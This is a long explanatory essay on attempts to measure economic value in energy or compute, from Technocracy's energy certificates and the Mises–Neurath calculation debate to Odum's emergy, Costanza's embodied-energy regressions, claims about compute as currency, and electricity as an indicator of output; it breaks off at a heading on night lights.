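Howard Scott, who described himself as an engineer, led Technocracy. He and his colleagues believed that machines had made scarcity obsolete. They argued that factories needed fewer workers every year, so wages could no longer buy everything the factories produced, and that this had caused the Depression. The movement's textbook, Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course*, names no author, but M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist later famous for his predictions about oil production, probably wrote much of it. A web edition, *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010), includes the lesson on the new economy.

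The scheme begins with an energy budget. A central authority, the Continental Control, would run all of North America's industry and decide how much energy the continent could use over the next two years. It would first set aside the energy for new factories, roads, houses, hospitals, schools and the care of children. Adults would share the rest equally, whether or not they were working, and most would work only from age 25 to 45.

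The course's example of an income is 100,000 kilogram calories (now called kilocalories) a day, or about 116 kilowatt-hours. People would spend it on goods, each priced at the energy a factory used divided by the number of items it made. A factory that used 50,000 kilowatt-hours to make 10,000 pairs of shoes would charge 5 kilowatt-hours a pair. By the course's estimate, a Ford needs a gallon of gasoline, about 34 kilowatt-hours, to travel 15 miles, so a whole day's income would cover about 50 miles of driving.

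*The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938), a pamphlet for the movement, describes how the certificates would work. Each adult would receive booklets of slips that nobody else could use. At each purchase, the clerk would record the item and its energy cost on a slip and cancel the slip. Certificates would therefore never circulate as money does, and people couldn't lend, sell or inherit them. Any balance would expire at the end of the period, because the Technocrats thought saving made production swing between boom and slump. If the public used only three billion tons of coal out of a budget of four billion, the unused billion would stay in the ground.

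Planners would also learn from the records what people wanted, down to the size and style of a shoe. Fezer adds that officials could, if necessary, trace a person's movements across the continent from their purchases.

### Rise and collapse, June 1932 to January 1933

Scott first tried to organize engineers after the First World War, but his group broke up in 1921 with its energy survey of North America unfinished. He revived the survey at Columbia University with the help of Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering. The New York Times covered the survey on June 16, 1932, and by that winter, with about a quarter of American workers unemployed, the movement was a national craze. Technocracy clubs had perhaps 250,000 members at their height in early 1933, according to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*.

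The organization depended on Scott, and the attention ruined his reputation. Time reported around the end of 1932 that he had run a small floor-polish business, that an employer had dropped him for producing nothing, and that former colleagues had wrongly believed he held a German doctorate. On January 13, 1933, he spoke on national radio from the Hotel Pierre in New York before 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists. He said little except that things were bad and would get worse without a technocracy. Columbia dissociated itself from him within days, and the movement split into two rival groups the same month.

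The survey was also weak. Its staff of about three dozen had energy charts ready for some 50 industries, promised 3,000, and talked about 300 more that they considered too significant to reveal. The published claims were dramatic and hard to check. Time's *Science* repeats the claim that 100 men could make all the bricks the country needed. Another claim was that American industrial equipment had a capacity of a billion horsepower and did the work of ten billion men. The conversion is about right, since the survey took a man's eight-hour day as 1.5 million foot-pounds and a one-horsepower engine delivers about 16 million in that time. But the figure measures capacity, so it counts idle machines the same as busy ones. The American Engineering Council accused the Technocrats of using questionable data and drawing unwarranted conclusions.

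None of this shows that the certificates would have failed, and no country has tried the plan. Scott sometimes said that Technocracy "proposes no solution", and Soddy wrote in February 1933 that outsiders were still waiting to learn exactly what the scheme was. The Study Course and Fezer's pamphlet came later, when most of the public had lost interest. A better organization could have hired a more credible leader and finished the survey, but it would still have had to decide what to do with the energy totals.

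### The debate over calculation without prices

Economists in Vienna had begun arguing about this more than a decade earlier. Otto Neurath, a philosopher and economist, had studied how governments in the First World War planned in tons and rations instead of prices. In 1919 he proposed that a socialist economy do the same in peacetime. He argued that prices leave out much of what matters, such as workers' health and the needs of future generations. He wanted planners to draw up several complete plans, each listing physical quantities such as coal, housing, food and hours of work, and the public to choose among them directly.

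Neurath did not think people could choose between plans by comparing them in energy or any other single unit. One of his examples was whether a country should save coal by having people work harder. The answer depends on how likely it is that water or solar power will replace coal, and on how much the living owe to people who might otherwise freeze a century from now. Totals in joules or dollars would hide the question citizens had to decide, so his argument for physical accounting is also an argument against energy certificates.

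Ludwig von Mises replied in a 1920 essay, *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He agreed that people can compare finished goods directly, since anyone can decide between a loaf and a shirt. Steel, machines and power are harder to compare because they pass through many stages and have thousands of possible uses. A country might have to choose between damming a waterfall, digging another coal mine, and burning its existing coal more efficiently. Each option takes a different mixture of labor, materials and time, and physical quantities alone don't show which is most economical. Mises argued that only market prices, formed when owners bid for these resources, can reduce the mixtures to one comparable figure.

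Friedrich Hayek added an argument about information, most famously in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users around the world use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Much of the knowledge that goes into the price is local and temporary, such as a foreman knowing that a machine will be idle on Thursday. A planner's table of tonnages and kilowatt-hours would leave out most of it.

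Socialist answers to Mises weaken his claim that only private markets can allocate resources rationally. Oskar Lange suggested in the 1930s that planners could set prices, watch for shortages and surpluses, and adjust the prices. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to calculate, for a given plan, how much extra output one more unit of each scarce input would allow. But both methods bring back weights that work like prices, and the weight on energy is only one of many.

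### The same electricity for a hospital and a smelter

Suppose a grid has 15,000 kilowatt-hours to allocate for a day. A hospital could use all of it, or an aluminum smelter could use it to make about a tonne of metal. Because a day at the hospital and a tonne of aluminum take about the same energy, energy accounting provides no basis for choosing between them.

Splitting the electricity into blocks of 5,000 kilowatt-hours makes the choice clearer. The dollar figures are invented, and the smelter's figure is what remains after it pays for its other inputs.

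| Use of 5,000 kilowatt-hours | Energy cost (kWh) | Worth of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital: operating rooms and ventilators | 5,000 | $200,000 |
| Hospital: heating and lighting the wards | 5,000 | $5,000 |
| Smelter: a third of a tonne of aluminum | 5,000 | $500 |
| Hospital: cooling empty offices | 5,000 | $200 |

The best allocation gives two blocks to the hospital and one to the smelter. A price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $500 a block, would produce this result without anyone at the power company knowing what the electricity was for. The hospital would buy two blocks and leave the empty offices uncooled, and the smelter would buy the third and just break even. The Technocrats would have supplied the hospital before anyone received a certificate, which seems humane, but the Continental Control could not have seen from their accounts that it should stop before cooling the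 empty offices.

The price works only because the bids reflect how much each use matters. If the hospital served poor patients and could offer just $300 to heat the wards, the smelter would get that block too, leaving the wards cold. Neurath's complaint about money applies here. The usual remedy is to give the hospital more money or guarantee its supply, but either requires someone to judge what heating is worth, and the energy total doesn't help with that.

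The certificates would have handled some other choices better. Planners would see which shoes sold and could make more of the popular styles. But they could not raise the price of something that was hard to produce for reasons other than energy. Fezer's accounts leave out human effort because it was less than 2 percent of all the energy used. An hour with the best surgeon in the country would therefore cost no more than an hour with the worst, as long as the lights and instruments were the same, and the haircuts in the earlier example would be almost free. People would have to queue for the best surgeon and for haircuts.

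Fezer defended the certificates by arguing that any necessity could become as plentiful as air, and he said they would not suit a society with scarce goods. But abundant power doesn't increase the number of skilled surgeons or lakeside houses, so these would still need some form of rationing.

The unit's purchasing power would not have stayed constant either. Scott liked energy because an erg, a small unit of energy, never changes, while the dollar does. A reviewer of five Technocracy books objected in the *Virginia Quarterly Review* in 1933 that an energy currency would lose value against goods as new sources of power and better methods appeared. The reviewer suspected that this was why Scott wanted to cancel the currency at short intervals. At the Technocrats' own prices, however, better methods would have made the currency more valuable. If the shoe factory halved its energy use, a pair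 would cost 2.5 kilowatt-hours instead of 5, and the same certificate would buy twice as many shoes.

### Energy and compute as the currency of the future

Technology executives have revived the language of energy money, though they mean different things by it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024 that compute would be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world. He explained that demand would depend on price. If compute is very cheap, people will have AI read their email all day, and if it is very expensive, they may save it for problems such as curing cancer. As with the hospital and the smelter, price decides which uses get the resource. Mises and Hayek would not have objected, because Altman was describing a valuable commodity that people buy with money.

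Two months later, on the All-In podcast, Altman suggested giving everyone a share of an AI model's compute, which they could use, sell or donate. The equal shares resemble the Technocrats' certificates, but people could sell their compute shares at the market price, which Technocracy specifically ruled out.

Elon Musk, whose maternal grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, led Technocracy's branch in Regina, Saskatchewan, has made a stronger claim. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Bitcoin is based on energy, and that governments can issue fake money but nobody can fake energy. A month later, he told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that energy was "the true currency" and that money would stop mattering once AI and robots could satisfy every human need.

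Bitcoin is a poor example of energy money. Mining new coins uses a great deal of electricity, but the owner of a coin can't exchange it for that electricity. The network also adjusts the difficulty of mining so that new coins appear on a fixed schedule, however much power the miners use. When the price of a coin rises, miners spend more on electricity to win one, so the energy cost follows the price.

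A currency that people could redeem for energy would avoid the calculation problem, as long as other prices were free to move. A baker could charge 30 kilowatt-hours for a loaf today and 35 tomorrow. But the currency's value would be unstable. If electricity fell from 10 cents to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price of a $3 loaf would rise from 30 kilowatt-hours to 60.

A currency of tokens would be far worse. At $10 per million tokens, the loaf costs 300,000 tokens. If the price of AI output falls by 94 percent a year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate, the loaf costs 5 million tokens a year later. That inflation of nearly 1,600 percent would wipe out almost all the value of savings and debts held in tokens. Soddy wanted a currency with constant purchasing power.

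Musk's prediction, like Fezer's, relies on abundance. If machines made everything plentiful, people would need no currency, not even energy. If energy stayed scarce enough to serve as a currency, people would still have to choose between uses that take the same number of kilowatt-hours.

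## Embodied energy and emergy as measures of value

The Technocrats priced a pair of shoes at the energy the shoe factory used. Total embodied energy also counts the energy used indirectly, such as in producing the leather, the sewing machines and perhaps the shoemakers' food. Interest in this measure grew quickly after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, and by 1980 there was statistical evidence that it followed market prices closely. Mirowski (1988), in *Energy and Energetics in Economic Theory*, remarked on how many natural scientists had each believed they were the first to identify energy as the only true economic value.

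### Adding up the indirect energy

Engels thought nobody could work out the energy value of a hammer. The calculation is difficult because making steel takes machines and making machines takes steel, so neither energy total can be worked out before the other. The economist Wassily Leontief solved this problem in the 1930s with input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other industry. In the 1970s Clark Bullard and Robert Herendeen at the University of Illinois applied his method to energy.

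Their rule is that the energy embodied in an industry's output equals the energy the industry uses itself plus the energy embodied in everything it buys. Writing this down for every industry at once gives as many equations as unknowns, and the solution is:

ε = e(I − A)⁻¹

Here e is the direct energy each industry uses per dollar of output, A records how much each industry buys from the others per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix (the matrix version of the number 1), and ε is embodied energy per dollar. Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse. It equals I + A + A² + A³ + …, so multiplying by it adds the energy used by suppliers, then by their suppliers, and so on up the chain.

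Suppose $1 of machines takes 0.5 kilowatt-hours and 50 cents of steel, while $1 of steel takes 4.4 kilowatt-hours and 20 cents of machines. Making the steel adds 2.2 kilowatt-hours to the machines' 0.5. Making the machines that the steelmaker wore out adds 0.05, the steel in those machines adds 0.22, and the additions shrink until the total settles at 3 kilowatt-hours. The same calculation gives 5 kilowatt-hours for $1 of steel. Per dollar of output, steelmaking uses almost nine times as much energy directly as machine-making, but only 1.7 times as much when indirect energy is included.

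Embodied energy accounting is useful for questions about energy itself. In *Energy and Economic Theory*, the economist Bertram Schefold considers people who switch from cars to bicycles and spend the money they save on beer in containers that take a great deal of energy to make. Much of the energy saving disappears, and only an account that includes indirect energy would show this.

Schefold also warned that the totals depend partly on analysts' conventions. A refinery turns one barrel of oil into gasoline, diesel and tar, and no law of physics determines how to divide the refinery's energy among them. The energy left in a plastic bottle depends on how someone burns it. Schefold called the school "energocracy", after the physiocrats, eighteenth-century French economists who traced all wealth to the land.

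### Emergy and its conversion factors

Howard Odum, an ecologist at the University of Florida, thought that embodied energy started the count too late. A ton of coal enters the usual calculation at the mine, although nature needed sunlight, rain and millions of years to make it. Odum's alternative, emergy, converts every input into the amount of solar energy it took to produce. The unit is the solar emjoule, and the conversion factor, called a transformity, is the number of solar emjoules behind one joule of a product:

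emergy = Σ (energy of each input × its transformity)

In 1996 Odum put the transformity of coal at about 40,000 solar emjoules per joule and that of electricity at about 170,000. A kilowatt-hour of electricity therefore has an emergy of about 6 × 10¹¹ solar emjoules, roughly four times that of a kilowatt-hour of energy in coal. Transformities let Odum add rain, fuel and human services into one total. *Energy Analysis Overview of Nations* (1983) applied the approach to whole countries, including Brazil, India, Poland and the United States. Odum (1991) hoped that evaluations based on "unchanging physical measures" would let societies choose good policies with less trial and error.

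The factors have changed, though, because each depends on an estimate of the planet's annual supply of sunlight, tidal energy and heat from inside the Earth. Odum raised his estimate from 9.44 × 10²⁴ solar emjoules in 1996 to 15.83 × 10²⁴ in 2000, which raised the factors by 68 percent. Rescaling every factor by the same amount doesn't affect comparisons within one study, but it distorts any study that mixes old factors with new ones.

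Cutler Cleveland, Robert Kaufmann and David Stern pointed out in 2000 that coal seams formed over hundreds of millions of years, so the amount of sunlight that went into them must vary enormously, yet analysts normally use one factor for all coal. They also objected that the factor for electricity depends on which kind of power station the analyst picks.

Odum's rules for joint products assign the whole emergy of a sheep to its wool and again to its mutton, because neither can be produced without the whole animal. This makes sense as a record of what nature had to supply. But adding the emergy of the wool to that of the mutton counts the sheep twice, whereas the prices of wool and mutton add up to the farmer's income from the sheep.

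### Net energy analysis in US policy

The choice of where to start counting energy soon mattered outside universities. A federal law of December 31, 1974, on nonnuclear energy research required officials to analyze and consider a new technology's potential net energy when they evaluated proposals. Net energy is the energy left from a source after subtracting the energy used to find, extract, process and deliver it. The clause did not set a minimum yield or prescribe a method.

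The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) was responsible for this. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed ERDA's progress in *Net Energy Analysis* (1977). ERDA's planning office had budgeted $672,000 for studies over about two years, but only the fossil fuel staff used the results routinely. The solar staff distrusted the methods and ranked their projects by other criteria. GAO's comparison of two studies of the same technologies shows why they distrusted the methods.

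| Technology | Energy out per unit in, study A | Energy out per unit in, study B |
|---|---|---|
| Oil shale | 25.6 | Less than it took |
| Geothermal power | 7.7 | 57.0 |
| Nuclear fission | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Solar electricity | 4.2 | Less than it took |

Study A would have favored oil shale over geothermal power, and study B would have ruled oil shale out. Much of the disagreement came from differences in what analysts counted. Some counted only extraction, processing and transport. Others added the fuel left in the ground, the energy workers used to get to their jobs, or the construction of towns near remote mines. The widest approach, which ERDA called eco-energetics, resembled Odum's. If a strip mine replaced grassland, this approach also counted the loss of the grass's cleaning of air and water.

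Supporters of the method had a good example in American crude oil, whose net energy yield had fallen to a tenth of its original level in 40 years while its price stayed fairly steady. Net energy therefore showed a problem that was not visible in the price. Opponents told GAO that a dollar figure reflects many more factors than a unit of energy does. Supporters agreed that net energy could only supplement other criteria. By net energy alone, importing oil was extremely attractive, even though the country had just been through an embargo.

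By 1982 the Department of Energy, which had taken over ERDA's work, had still not performed the analysis the law required. In *DOE Funds New Energy Technologies Without Estimating Potential Net Energy Yields* (1982), GAO rejected the department's arguments against the method and recommended common data and cost estimates. The department disagreed with the recommendations and did not act on them. GAO later closed them as not implemented, explaining that congressional interest had subsided after budget cuts.

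Net energy analysis at least compares like with like, since both sides of the ratio are energy. It indicates whether a fuel is getting harder to obtain, and researchers still calculate it under the name "energy return on investment". Using energy to measure value is harder, because it requires explaining the price of something like a haircut in terms of energy.

### Costanza's test against market prices

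Robert Costanza, who had written his doctorate under Odum, tested this on the US economy. In *Embodied Energy and Economic Valuation* (1980), he calculated embodied energy for about 90 sectors in the 1960s and early 1970s and compared it with the dollar value of their output. The editors of *Science* at first rejected the paper without review, but reversed their decision after the economist Herman Daly, who doubted Costanza's interpretation, wrote to them supporting its consideration.

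Direct energy use had almost no correlation with the value of output. Neither did embodied energy in the standard calculation. But when Costanza added solar energy and the energy behind labor and government services, the R² rose to between 0.85 and 0.98. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for.)

Herendeen criticized this result in 1981, then worked on it with Costanza. Costanza and Herendeen (1984), in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy*, used 87 sectors for 1963, 1967 and 1972 and left out solar energy. Their key step was to treat households and government as industries. Households buy goods and sell labor, while government buys goods and labor and provides public services in return for taxes.

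GDP counts the $300 that households in the five-firm economy spend on legal work as final output, while Costanza and Herendeen's method counts it as an input to the production of labor. Under their method, final output consists only of investment (including investment in people), changes in stocks and net exports, which together came to between 63 and 75 percent of conventional gross national product in the three years.

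In each year the R² was about 0.98 for all 87 sectors, and 0.85 to 0.87 without households and government, which are so large that they strongly influence the fitted line. For these figures, the two researchers assigned fuel to the industries that burn it. When they instead assigned it to the five industries that extract or distribute energy, the R² without households and government was about 0.25, but it rose to about 0.88 once they also excluded the energy industries.

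The R² of 0.87 overstates the support for the theory because the regression compares totals, and a big industry tends to have both a large output and a large energy use. A better test is whether a dollar of output embodies the same energy in every industry. In 1967 a dollar of paving materials embodied about 530,000 British thermal units (one unit is about 1,055 joules), and a dollar of real estate services embodied 31,000. Costanza and Herendeen also reported a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.64, so an industry's energy per dollar typically differed from the average by well over half of the average.

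*Use of Embodied Energy Values to Price Environmental Factors* (Lavine and Butler, 1982) reported that embodied energy, measured in units of sunlight, might explain 92 to 99 percent of the variation in value across 87 sectors and 95 to 99 percent over time from 1929 to 1976. The comparison over time is weak evidence, because almost anything that grows with an economy will show a similar fit.

### Whether the fit is an artifact

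The economist David Huettner argued in *Science* in 1982 that the correlation between embodied energy and dollar value came from the arithmetic, a point Herendeen had made a year earlier. Wages are typically 30 to 50 percent of an industry's costs, so giving every dollar of wages the same energy figure brings industries' total energy per dollar closer together, however energy relates to value.

Costanza and Herendeen replied by testing the 1967 data with invented wage bills in place of the real ones, keeping everything else the same. If adding any large labor input created the fit, the invented figures should have produced about as good a fit as the real ones.

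| Labor input | R² | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 1.02 |
| Actual wages | 0.866 | 0.64 |
| Same share of value added in every industry | 0.832 | 0.65 |
| Same share of total inputs in every industry | 0.457 | 0.97 |
| Mirror image of actual wages | 0.013 | 1.22 |

The mirror image gives low wage bills to industries whose real ones are high, and high wage bills to industries whose real ones are low. This eliminates the correlation, so adding labor does not guarantee a good fit. The two researchers were right on the narrow point.

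But the experiment doesn't rescue the energy theory of value, because the real wage figures have a special property. They come from the same accounts as the dollar values that embodied energy is supposed to predict. Each dollar of an industry's sales pays for its purchases, its wages and its taxes, and whatever remains is property income, meaning profit, interest and rent. Let G be the table of purchases with labor and government included, and g the property income per dollar of sales. The accounts then have to satisfy the first of these equations, and the second gives embodied energy:

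1 = g(I − G)⁻¹

ε = e(I − G)⁻¹

The 1 is a row of ones, since each dollar of output is worth a dollar. The two equations apply the same matrix to different figures, so embodied energy per dollar is equal in all industries exactly when direct energy use, e, is proportional to property income, g. Herendeen proved this in 1981, and the 1984 paper acknowledges that a fairly high correlation between e and g explains the result.

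So Costanza found a real but limited regularity. Industries with a lot of machinery and buildings earn more property income and also burn more fuel. Any other quantity that followed property income equally well, such as the tonnage of equipment, would fit just as well after passing through the same matrix. The mirror-image wages fail because they break the accounting identity, and they would also break it in an account kept in tons.

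Costanza and Herendeen thought their result held for large groups of goods, as the gas laws hold for large numbers of molecules, but did not expect it to hold for single transactions. In *Toward a sustainable and desirable future*, Costanza later said that "energy cost" is a more accurate term than "energy value", and accepted that neither GDP nor embodied energy fully measures what contributes to human well-being. Odum had disliked the original finding for the opposite reason to the economists. He believed that money left out too much to correlate with true value.

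### Matter, mushrooms and purposes

The argument for energy was theoretical as well as statistical. Classical economists had looked for a primary input, one that production needs but doesn't produce, on which to base all prices. Labor doesn't qualify because workers need food and shelter, and land and machines don't because they need work and fuel. Costanza argued that energy is different because every process requires it, nothing can substitute for it, and it is practically the only thing that crosses the boundary between the Earth and space. Costanza and Neill (1984) compared building a structure to pumping water uphill. The energy used to build the structure indicates how much order it contains, just as the energy used to pump the water indicates how much energy the reservoir holds.

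Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who had done much to bring thermodynamics into his subject, rejected this. In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation* (1979), he condemned the "energetic dogma" that only energy counts and insisted that "matter matters, too." He thought matter could never be completely recycled, because nobody can collect all the particles that wear off things like tires and coins, and he proposed treating this as a fourth law of thermodynamics.

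His fourth law has few supporters as physics. The biosphere has recycled water, carbon and nitrogen for billions of years using sunlight, and Schefold noted that with enough energy, materials and labor, people could recover almost any material from the ocean. But the economic objection does not depend on the law. As long as people have to dig for copper, two goods with the same embodied energy can contain different amounts of copper, and the one with more will cost more.

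In *Thermodynamic and Economic Concepts as Related to Resource-Use Policies*, an exchange with Stuart Burness and Ronald Cummings, Daly denied that the entropy law, which says that useful energy always degrades into less useful forms, implies an energy theory of value. Useful things need available energy, but Georgescu-Roegen had pointed out that a poisonous mushroom, which nobody wants to eat, has plenty of it too. The reservoir analogy fails for the same reason. Water pumped uphill can drive a turbine on the way down, but a badly designed machine takes as much energy to build as a good one.

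Daly also questioned the treatment of households, because counting food as an input to labor, as coal is an input to steel, implies that people exist to serve production. Costanza and Herendeen accepted that this was a philosophical question with no universally correct answer. They thought their treatment suited adding up past costs, because people had already made their choices, but left open whether it was right for forecasting.

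### When one input can price everything

An example shows the effect of converting labor into energy. Good A takes 10 megawatt-hours of energy and 2 hours of labor, and good B takes 0.5 megawatt-hours and 10 hours. Energy costs $50 per megawatt-hour and labor $40 an hour. If neither good earns a profit, A's price is $580 and B's is $425.

| | Good A | Good B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used directly | 10 MWh | 0.5 MWh | 20 |
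| Labor used directly | 2 hours | 10 hours | 0.2 |
| Price | $580 | $425 | 1.36 |
| Total in energy, with an hour of labor as 0.8 MWh | 11.6 MWh | 8.5 MWh | 1.36 |
| Total in labor, with 1 MWh as 1.25 hours | 14.5 hours | 10.625 hours | 1.36 |

Direct energy predicts these prices very poorly. Counting each hour of labor as 0.8 megawatt-hours, the amount of energy $40 buys, makes energy match the prices exactly. Costanza and Herendeen's method also gives 0.8 megawatt-hours per hour when workers spend their whole wage on A and B, in any mixture, and the equations for A, B and labor are solved together. The result is exact because payments for energy are the only property income in this economy, which is the condition Herendeen had proved.

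Labor would serve equally well as the unit. Converting energy into hours of labor at the ratio of their prices ($50/$40) gives totals of 14.5 and 10.625 hours, which are in the same ratio as before. Any good with a price, such as paper clips, would also work, because each conversion divides the dollar prices by a constant.

The conversion also makes a seemingly physical quantity depend on market prices. Suppose wages rise to $50 an hour but nothing changes in the factories, including fuel use. An hour of labor now counts as 1 megawatt-hour, so A embodies 12 megawatt-hours instead of 11.6, and B embodies 10.5 instead of 8.5.

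Physical data can determine relative prices without this help, but only under the conditions Paul Samuelson set out in his non-substitution theorem of 1951. Georgescu-Roegen proved a version of the theorem in the same volume. The economy must have one scarce input that nobody produces. Each process must make a single product with constant returns to scale, so that doubling the inputs doubles the output, and competition must remove any extra profit. Relative prices then depend only on the methods of production, while demand determines how much of each good people make. If demand for shoes doubles, their price relative to other goods stays the same.

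Even there, interest complicates the result. If two cheeses take the same energy to make but one has to age for five years, the aged cheese will cost about 28 percent more at an interest rate of 5 percent. Hannon, Costanza and Herendeen (1986), in *Measures of Energy Cost and Value in Ecosystems*, relied on conditions like Samuelson's to treat energy costs as prices in nature. This was reasonable, since an ecosystem gets its energy from sunlight and no one in it collects rent. To handle time, they counted the energy needed to replace worn-out biomass in the current period. They also warned that the method breaks down if the processes change, or if a single category combines species that work in different ways.

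A human economy has many scarce inputs, such as lakeside land and surgeons' skill, and a shift in demand can raise the price of one without changing any energy total.

Marx gave another reason to treat one input as special. He thought profit arises because workers perform more labor than is embodied in the goods their wages buy. The economist John Roemer showed in 1982 that the same reasoning applies to every basic commodity, meaning one that goes directly or indirectly into everything else. His generalized commodity exploitation theorem proves that an economy can make a profit exactly when producing a unit of each basic commodity takes less than one unit of that commodity. In the earlier two-industry economy, $1 of steel takes about 11 cents of steel, counting every round of suppliers, so steel is "exploited" there in the same sense as labor. Energy is "exploited" in this sense when its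 net yield is positive. Profit therefore gives no reason to single out energy or labor as the source of value.

### Compute as the one input

The best case for a compute theory of value comes from a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, of a future economy in which AI can perform all economically valuable work. As computing capacity expands in the model, output comes to grow in proportion to it, and wages approach the value of the compute needed to do the same work. For example, if an AI system could do an hour of an accountant's work with two chip-hours at $3 each, the accountant could charge no more than $6 for that hour. Labor would then have a price in compute, much as it had a price in energy in the example of goods A and B.

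That economy doesn't exist yet, and a law firm's bill, for example, still mostly reflects people's time. Even if it did exist, compute would not meet Samuelson's conditions, because compute is itself a product. A chip-hour requires a chip, electricity, a building and staff, each of which requires other things. If machines could manufacture chips and power stations without limit, compute would become cheap, and the prices of other goods would depend on whatever remained scarce, such as energy, ore or land. Compute could dominate prices for a while if chip factories took years to build, but it would then be one bottleneck among several.

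Compute is also not uniform, a problem it shares with energy. For 1972, Costanza and Herendeen had to count a unit of electricity as almost 3.8 units of fuel in the ground because of losses in power stations, but they could base that figure on the physics of actual plants. The right rate for converting chips into H100-equivalents depends on the job. The methods of production also change constantly. If one company's model needs ten times as much compute as another's to review the same contract, the customer has no reason to pay ten times as much. Schefold raised this problem for Marx's idea of "socially necessary" techniques, which is ambiguous when several techniques compete and none has become dominant.

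Constant returns are even further from the facts. On the figures given earlier, training a leading model takes about 10²⁶ FLOP and a reply takes about 10¹⁴. The compute embodied in a reply therefore depends on how many replies people ask for:

| Replies over the model's life | Training compute per reply (FLOP) | Total per reply (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10¹⁵ | 11 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 trillion | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
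| 10 trillion | 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The same answer from the same model embodies ten times as much compute in the first case as in the last. Under the non-substitution theorem, by contrast, demand has no effect on what a good costs to make. Training also has joint products. One run yields a system that can translate, write code and help train smaller models, and any division of the 10²⁶ FLOP among these uses is a convention. An analyst would also have to decide whether to include failed experiments. A similar boundary choice led ERDA to two opposite answers on oil shale.

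Finally, prices in the AI industry include large rents, meaning income above what it takes to keep a supplier in business. Nvidia's gross margin was 75 percent in its 2025 fiscal year, so a quarter of its revenue covered the direct cost of what it sold. A rent that every buyer of compute pays equally would raise the price of compute without changing the relative prices of goods made from compute alone, but rents on particular models do change them. Suppose two companies each use one chip-hour, at a cost of $3, to produce a batch of answers, so that both batches embody the same compute. One company runs a freely available model that any competitor can copy, and has to sell its batch for $4. The other has the only model that can do the task reliably, and sells its batch for $30.

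## Electricity and useful work as indicators of economic output

A quantity that fails as a measure of value can still be a good sign of activity. Almost everything an economy produces takes some energy, so if a country's power use drops by a tenth in a month, its output has probably fallen too. Economists who use energy this way only need it to rise and fall with output in a way they can predict:

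growth in GDP ≈ growth in electricity use − growth in electricity intensity

Electricity intensity is the electricity an economy uses per dollar of real GDP. If electricity use grows 3 percent and intensity falls 1 percent, GDP has grown about 4 percent. Meters measure electricity use, but calculating intensity requires knowing GDP, so economists have to assume how intensity changed, usually based on past years. Over a few months the assumption is fairly safe, because factories and offices can't replace most of their equipment that fast. Power companies collect meter data for billing and to keep the grid stable, so the data are available long before GDP figures and would be harder for a government to inflate.

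### Kilowatt-hours in the US industrial production index

The Federal Reserve publishes a monthly index of the output of American factories, mines and utilities. For many industries that can't report physical output, such as tons or barrels, every month, the Fed used electricity consumption to estimate it. The Fed collected this data by surveying utilities, as well as manufacturers and mines that generated their own power. The survey covered about half of all electricity sales to manufacturers in 1997, according to the Federal Reserve's *Electric Power Explanatory Notes*. To correct for the missing half, the Fed scaled the figures to more complete data from the Census of Manufactures and an annual survey.

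Producers of nuclear material for civilian use accounted for a far larger share of industrial electricity use than of industrial value added, so a change at a few plants could move the electricity total without much change in output. The Fed therefore published a second total that excluded these producers.

The survey ended with the data for October 2005. Participation was voluntary, and by 2004 coverage was nearly 40 percent below its 1993 peak, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization*. The Fed switched the twenty industries that still relied on electricity data to production-worker hours. It also invited public comment on ending the survey and received none. The Fed cited the falling response, so the episode shows that a physical indicator can fail because companies stop reporting, not that electricity had stopped tracking factory output.

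### Hidden output in the former Soviet Union

After the Soviet Union collapsed, official GDP in its former republics fell much faster than electricity use. Two World Bank economists, Kaufmann and Kaliberda (1996), in *Integrating the Unofficial Economy into the Dynamics of Post-Socialist Economies*, took the gap as a measure of business that firms were hiding from the state. They assumed that total output, official and unofficial, moved one for one with electricity, which economists call an elasticity of one. Earlier research suggested that about 12 percent of Soviet activity was unofficial in 1989. The calculation for Ukraine is simple subtraction:

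| Ukraine (total output in 1989 = 100) | 1989 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output, estimated from electricity use | 100 | 74.7 |
| Official GDP | 88 | 38.8 |
| Unofficial output (the difference) | 12 | 35.9 |
| Unofficial share of the total | 12% | 48% |

Across the eleven former Soviet republics in the sample, the average unofficial share tripled to 36 percent, ranging from about 10 percent in Uzbekistan to more than half in Azerbaijan and Georgia. Surveys in Ukraine provide some support for these estimates. Private and other nonstate firms there estimated that 47 to 59 percent of their business was unofficial.

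Changing the starting share from 12 percent to 8 or 16 moves the Ukrainian figure for 1994 by only about two points. The elasticity matters much more, because subtraction magnifies any error in it. Suppose Ukraine used 20 percent more electricity per unit of output in 1994 than in 1989, since a half-idle factory still has to light and heat the whole building. Total output would then be about 62, and unofficial output would be 23 instead of 36, or 38 percent of the total. Kaufmann and Kaliberda knew about this problem and about several that had the opposite effect, such as rising electricity prices and a shift toward industries that use less power. They thought the errors roughly cancelled. The most cautious of their alternative assumptions still gave 44 percent, but allowed for an efficiency loss of only 5 percent.

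Later work was less favorable. *Electricity Intensity and Hidden Economy in Post-Socialist Countries* examined 18 economies and found that ordinary changes in the mix of industries explained more of the differences in how electricity intensity changed than the hidden economy did. Hanousek and Palda (2005) argued that the relationship between electricity and output was shifting too quickly in these countries for the method to work. A constant elasticity is an especially poor assumption for a country that is closing steel mills and opening shops, which is also the kind of country where official GDP is least reliable.

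### Night lights

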